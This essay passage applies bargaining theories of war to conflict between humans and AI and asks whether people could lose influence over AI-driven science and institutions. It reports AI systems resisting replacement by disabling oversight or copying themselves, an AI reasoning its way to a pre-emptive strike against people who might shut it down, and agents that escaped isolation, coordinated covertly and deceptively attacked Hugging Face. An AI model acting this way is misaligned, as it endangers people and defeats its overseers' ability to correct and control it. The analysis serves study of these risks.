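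Fighting now is worth (0.7 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.3 to people. If they don't fight, the most they can get this year is 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to them, so the system can offer them 0.1 and expect them to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to them, so they attack because fighting now is worth more.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people everything this year and 0.4 next year. People would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the system 0.6 instead of 0.5. But next year the system would have no reason to hand over the 0.4, and both sides know this now. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Better communication doesn't remove it, because neither side has misunderstood anything. He points out that the weakening side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to start a war.

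The stronger side could solve the problem by giving up part of what makes it stronger. An AI system might, for example, hand over some of its computers. People could also try to build a system that keeps its promises even when it would gain by breaking them, and examine its activations to confirm that they had succeeded. But the system might later change itself, and it would have no comparable way to confirm that a future government would keep people's promises.

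### Goldstein's case that AI and people might go to war

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He expects people and such systems to disagree about who would win a war more often than human enemies do. People can learn little from a system's score on a multiple-choice test about how it would do in a war. There has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and biological weapons might have no effect on software. People would also have little idea how a system planned to win, and it may behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones its developers tested.

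Goldstein notes that people and AI systems could find the outcome of a conflict equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. He adds that they may nonetheless disagree, because they may analyse the same evidence in very different ways and many people may refuse to believe that AI systems could win. Uncertainty can also favour peace, since in Fearon's model the range of acceptable deals is wider when the parties dislike risk.

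Failed understanding can lead to war most directly when people and the AI reason differently. Suppose the system gives people all its data and a detailed simulation of how it would defeat them, but nobody can follow the simulation. Sharing information has not produced agreement, and people have to decide whether to believe a forecast from the party that would benefit if they gave in. Fearon would attribute such a disagreement to limits on people's ability to reason, which he suspects may matter more than military secrets when states disagree about their relative strength.

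Goldstein also expects commitment problems. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they may improve faster once they help to develop their successors. Some disputes would be especially hard to settle because any agreement would change the balance of power. For example, an AI system would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch, and people would become weaker if they let it improve itself. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often keep reaching agreements when power shifts gradually, so many small upgrades, each followed by a new agreement, would probably be safer than one large upgrade.

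His third concern is that a war might be hard to limit. Human enemies have often kept to limits that both could recognise without negotiating, such as not crossing a coast or not using poison gas. These limits work best when each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or prisoners, and the computers they run on may be inside human cities. Both sides might therefore want to keep the war small but have no obvious limit to keep to.

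People could try to create such lines in advance, perhaps in a contact language like those that grew up in trading zones. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a list of targets for retaliation. The list would match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Both sides would then have a border to respect, but the systems could also use the territory as a base for fighting.

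### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilisations hide from one another. None can be sure what another intends or how quickly it will grow stronger, so any civilisation that finds another tries to destroy it at once. People and an AI system might reason the same way. If the system couldn't tell whether people would shut it down, and people couldn't tell whether it would attack, each might strike first even though both would prefer peace. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI system would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them.

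The comparison combines the fear of unknown intentions with the advantage of attacking first, and that advantage alone can prevent peace. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if it struck first and 0.6 if B did, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A would rather attack than accept less than 0.8 of the prize, and B would rather attack than let A have more than 0.7. No peaceful split would last, even if each side knew exactly what the other wanted.

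Unknown intentions matter when both sides prefer peace but would want to attack if they expected to be attacked. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, thought that mutual fear could drive even them to war. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that rational opponents would not fall into this spiral, and Fearon thinks a small number of states could easily avoid it by talking. Fearon also points out that European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first but had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July.

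People and AI systems also know much more about each other than Liu's hunters do. People build the systems, test them and can examine their activations, and the systems learn from human writing. A failed attack would also remove any doubt about the attacker's intentions. The comparison would fit better if systems could copy themselves to computers nobody knew about.

Knowing an opponent better doesn't always make peace more likely. In Liu's sequel, *Death's End*, Earth holds off a stronger enemy by threatening to reveal both worlds' locations to other civilizations that would destroy them. When a gentler person takes control of the threat, the enemy correctly judges that she won't carry it out and attacks almost immediately.

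### Legal rights for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein propose changing what each side stands to gain. Under today's law, a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at will. They argue that the company has good reason to do so if the system's goals differ even partly from its own, which gives the system reason to resist. They cite studies in which models learned that their developers would replace them, and then disabled oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In one of these studies, however, the models were pursuing goals that the researchers had given them for the test.

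They represent the conflict with these payoffs, in which an attack by people can mean shutting the system down or retraining it:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI for violence wouldn't deter it, because it already expects people to delete it.

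A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make the AI better off obeying than fighting, people would have to give it more than 1,000 of that. The arrangement wouldn't be stable, because people would keep less than 2,999 when they could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect the right once doing so left them worse off.

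Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They don't think humans and AI systems could rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since the victims of a breach wouldn't be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of smaller deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Both sides would gain from each deal, and the prospect of many more would give each a reason to keep the other alive. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

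With the payoffs in the table, each side would prefer peace to a successful attack only if trade were worth more than 2,000 to it. Expecting to meet again wouldn't be enough, because the victim of a successful attack can't retaliate in the next round. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack, since fighting back is worth 1,000 and staying peaceful is worth nothing, so each side would want peace only if it believed the other did too. Communication becomes more useful here, because neither side gains by deceiving the other into lowering its guard. Law would also help, by making clear to both sides what counts as peaceful behaviour.

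Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell because they could keep a comparative advantage. An AI system might hire them for work it could do better itself because its own time was worth more elsewhere. Suppose an hour of a system's work earns $1,000 in drug design. If it needs an hour to inspect a bridge and a person needs ten, it gains by paying the person anything under $1,000. But if it can make another copy of itself and run it for $5 an hour, it won't pay the person more than $5 for the whole inspection, which is 50 cents for each hour they work. Trading with people would also have to be worth more to the system than taking the land and power stations they use.

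### When one side is much stronger

Both works mostly set aside AI systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. Goldstein compares people facing such systems to ants whose hill someone steps on, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a conflict.

Fearon's formula still allows for peace in this case, but on terrible terms for people. If A would win with probability 0.999 and fighting would cost it 0.001 of the prize, it won't accept less than 0.998. People would get at most 0.2%, and if war would cost them more than they could expect to win, they would do better to accept nothing than to fight. If the system had created enormous wealth, 0.2% might be enough to live on, but people couldn't make it keep paying them.

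Such a system's behavior would depend largely on its goals. In a forum discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter finds it plausible that an AI system would try to take control if it was powerful, acted as a single agent and cared nothing for people. The commenter thinks the outcome is hard to predict if the system doesn't act as a single agent or shares some of people's values. A shared language would make little difference to a system that understood people thoroughly but didn't care about them.

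People who expected to lose this much might act before the system became so strong, as in the two-year example. The same reasoning applies between countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the risk of war is significant before any state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more to this risk than secret information does. The risk could exist even between states that have translators, embassies and centuries of experience with one another.

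### How much depends on understanding

Suppose people and AI systems understood each other's reasoning completely and nothing else changed. Disagreements that arise because one side can't follow the other's evidence would disappear, and the two sides could agree more easily on limits to a war. But each could still bluff about what it knew, and people in the two-year example would still attack.

If the two sides instead had the same aims but couldn't follow each other's reasoning, the system would have no reason to exaggerate and there would be no prize to fight over. A misunderstood instruction might still harm people, and they might resist a system that was trying to help them. That could be very serious, but a system that shared their aims would want them to correct it. If people could always switch a system off, it could not start a war, even if it confused or opposed them.

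Opposed aims, and enough power to act on them, therefore seem to account for more of the risk of deliberate conflict than failed understanding does, though nobody can reliably estimate how much each contributes. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

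The causes also affect one another. People who can't tell what a system wants may give power to one whose aims conflict with theirs, so a failure of understanding can create the dangerous situation. Greater power can also make a given misunderstanding more dangerous. If war would do each side damage equal to 10% of the value at stake, their estimates of who would win can differ by up to 20 percentage points before a deal becomes impossible. If greater power reduces the damage to the AI system to 1%, the limit falls to 11 points. But once the system is overwhelmingly strong, both sides will probably agree about who would win. Misunderstanding is therefore most likely to cause a war while either side might win.

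## Whether people would be cut off from knowledge and decisions

People could also be cut off from knowledge and decisions without a war. AI systems might treat people well but work mostly with one another. People would then receive medicines, forecasts and rulings that they couldn't connect with anything they knew, and their opinions would gradually stop affecting what happened.

### Living on translations

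The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) described something like this in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*. He writes as the editor of a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. The superior minds in the story are "metahumans", people who received a gene therapy as embryos. They share their findings directly from brain to brain, so journals can print only second-hand accounts in human language, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

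Human scientists have therefore turned to interpreting metahuman science. Some try to decipher the translated papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. A few study a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a portable neutrino detector that metahumans also made and no human fully understands.

Nobody in the story is hostile, there is plenty for everyone, and the editor thinks people are in no danger of extinction. But a parent who gives a child the therapy must either watch the child grow incomprehensible or keep the child away from metahuman culture. The editor defends human research partly because metahumans may overlook what people need, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an adult's mind to the metahuman level. The story shows how people could enjoy all the products of a science and have no say in which questions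 it pursues, though it can't show that any of this is likely.

### Laboratories, clinics and regulators

Carter, a computational biologist, similarly fears in his 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem* that the knowledge AI systems produce will become incompatible with human understanding. He separates this from the problem of seeing inside a neural network, because he is concerned with its output.

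Carter expects AI scientists to have no reason of their own to keep to human categories, and thinks they may write mainly for each other. In January 2026, users registered more than 2.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some of them stopped using English. He admits that little on Moltbook resembled science, but thinks research agents that developed their own conventions this way would produce work that people couldn't read. AI systems might adopt a new set of basic concepts in months, which has usually taken human scientists generations.

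Yet people don't benefit from a discovery until someone turns it into a therapy, a material or a policy. A chemist has to make the drug, a hospital has to test it and a regulator has to read the results. Carter therefore thinks people could lose the benefit of discoveries that these institutions can't interpret. They could also miss discoveries that are clear but buried among too many others. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical papers gives some idea of the possible scale. If AI systems proposed 10,000 plausible drugs a year and hospitals could test only 100, someone would have to choose which 100 to test, and no committee could read all the proposals.

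Carter's own example suggests that institutions need less understanding than he fears. Millions of people take metformin for diabetes, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter points out that it came from a long series of human experiments, beginning with herbal medicine. But a doctor who prescribes it needs to know the dose, the side effects and which patients it helps, and a trial could establish all of these for a drug invented by a machine. Similarly, in physics, programs developed by Mario Krenn and his colleagues have designed quantum experiments that physicists had not thought of, and laboratories have carried out many of them. Physicists usually need weeks to work out why such a design works.

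As long as people run the laboratories and regulatory agencies, they have some control over AI science. A regulator, for example, can refuse a drug if it can't make sense of the trial. That control would weaken if the regulator asked an AI system which 100 of 10,000 candidate drugs to test. People would still conduct every trial and sign every approval, but the system would have decided which drugs they considered. If robots ran the laboratories and AI systems reviewed the results, people would have very little control left.

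Carter doesn't want to slow research down. He proposes archives designed for AI-generated findings, along with AI systems that specialise in explaining discoveries to people. These systems would help, but people would have to judge whether the explanations were right.

### Seventy thousand messages

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how difficult that can be. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to keep the agents apart, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared storage system, and several hundred went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days.

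If each message or file contained 100 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

70,000 × 100 ÷ 250 = 28,000 minutes,

which is about 467 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work. The figure of 100 words is only an assumption. Most of the messages that METR prints are much shorter, while many of the files were compressed archives that nobody could simply read. The agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions, were far longer. METR had about 1,300 of them, often many millions of tokens each. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a single reader would need some 31 years of full-time work.

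The messages were also hard to follow. The first one on the main message board was

zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

The agent was asking for ideas about bug ARV010841. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the faulty code's output, so the agent couldn't exploit the bug. The "zz" put the message at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. Agents also called one another "poisoned" if they had already seen the answer to their task in a way they thought a grader would punish.

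METR found such messages difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. With enough effort, the investigators worked out what many messages meant and could trace almost any message to its sender. The incident is evidence that sheer volume and drifting language can make messages hard to follow, but it gives no sign of alien concepts. The drift was fast. In about four days, the agents developed personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing each other's plans, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation.

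The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to understand. One agent missed a large amount of data. Another described how an attacking agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

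METR also says that nobody could have done a similar investigation in that time without AI. Scientists who relied on Carter's explainers would similarly know far more than they could have found out alone, but they could check only a small part of it. METR was studying events that had already finished, whereas anyone who wanted to intervene in the agents' decisions would have had to understand the messages as they appeared.

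AI systems can understand people much more easily than people can understand AI systems. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a company can test thousands of versions of a message on its users and keep whatever works. Researchers may need months to explain one behavior of one model, and by then its developer may have replaced the model. If this continues, AI systems will become better at predicting people than people are at predicting AI systems.

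### When institutions no longer need people

People could be cut off from decisions for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Even a dictator has reason to educate people if the economy depends on their skills. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

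They expect AI to weaken both kinds. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI systems did most jobs better and more cheaply, companies would pay far less in wages, and people would have much less money to influence what companies produce. A company that insisted on human review of every decision would fall behind faster rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies enriched by AI could also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to use the state to correct the economy.

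None of this requires an AI system to seek power, because even a perfectly obedient system can replace a worker whose refusal used to matter. At present, if the engineers in the dam example refuse to empty the reservoir, the river authority has to listen, because nobody else can operate the gates. Once the system operates them, the authority loses nothing by ignoring the engineers' objections. This would be true even if the engineers understood all of the system's reasons.

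Failed understanding would still make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect financial markets to become too fast and complex for people to make informed decisions about them. They also suggest that people might need help from AI systems to take part in some areas of culture, as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. People may stop learning before machines can replace them. A student who expects AI to run every dam in ten years has little reason to become an engineer, and the resulting shortage of engineers would give the authority that runs the dams another reason to rely on AI.

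In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worst outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

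*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and a related scenario for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If millions of people lost their wages, voters might demand limits on AI, or companies might lose the customers whose spending paid for better systems. Either could halt progress while institutions still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to turn governments and public opinion in favour of AI. The outcome would probably depend on how fast people lost their jobs, since sudden losses would be easier to notice and oppose than gradual ones.

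The historical evidence is mixed on whether people need to be economically useful to keep their influence. Many governments that live on oil revenue, and so need few taxpayers, are autocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. These examples suggest that laws and elections can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But the officials, police and soldiers who carry out these governments' decisions are human, and most have a personal interest in how retired people are treated because their own parents will retire. Laws and elections might protect people less if AI did those jobs.

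### Go and chess after superhuman programs

Go gives some evidence that superhuman machines can leave people knowing more than before. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues collected more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the player's move gave a 52% chance and the program's gave 55%, for example, the player had lost three percentage points.

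The professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that had never been recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop thinking for themselves once a machine outplays them.

There are three reasons for caution. Because a program did the grading, players who memorised a program's usual openings would have scored better. A move can also be new to the record of human games even if the player first saw it on a computer. Finally, nearly every professional could use the programs, so the researchers had no similar group without them for comparison. Even so, professionals clearly learned something that helped them in real games, where they had no program to consult.

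Carter says that today's top chess grandmasters are also stronger than any earlier generation, because they study with computers. Ratings are poor evidence for this, since they compare players only with their contemporaries. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 exceeds Garry Kasparov's best of 2851, but Carlsen reached it in 2014, three years before AlphaZero. A more informative test would be to have a program grade the moves of both generations, as Shin and colleagues did for Go. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas provide slight but direct evidence that machines can teach strong players.

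Chess players have gained knowledge, but they have lost authority and no longer contribute to the best play. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, but after AlphaZero, according to Carter, a human partner added nothing. Tournament spectators now look at a computer's evaluation to see who is winning, and grandmasters accept many of its evaluations without fully understanding them.

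### How far games are a guide

Games make it unusually easy to learn from a machine. The rules never change, so a player who spends a year studying one program can use the lessons against any opponent. In science, as Carter points out, a powerful system could change the basic concepts of the field. A Go player can also try a hundred moves in an evening and see each one evaluated within seconds, whereas a doctor may have to wait ten years to learn whether a treatment prevents a disease.

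A reader who commented on Carter's essay at Asimov Press, its publisher, argued that a chess program can be shown to be better because it wins, but that if a system understood the world in ways people never could, it might be impossible to show even that it was doing science. The argument goes too far for discoveries with visible results, such as a drug that cures patients, but it is fair for a theory that nobody can test for decades.

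Human Go and chess also survive because people protect them. Tournament organisers ban players from using computers during games, and spectators want to watch people play. A hospital couldn't ban AI without giving some patients worse treatment, and a company that banned it might go bankrupt.

Institutions could still copy the way players train. The river authority could ask its engineers to decide what to do about each dam before seeing the system's recommendation, and then to study the differences. The engineers would keep enough skill to question a strange recommendation, and some of them could still run the river if the system failed. But the authority would be paying for skills it hardly ever seemed to need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate that kind of expense.
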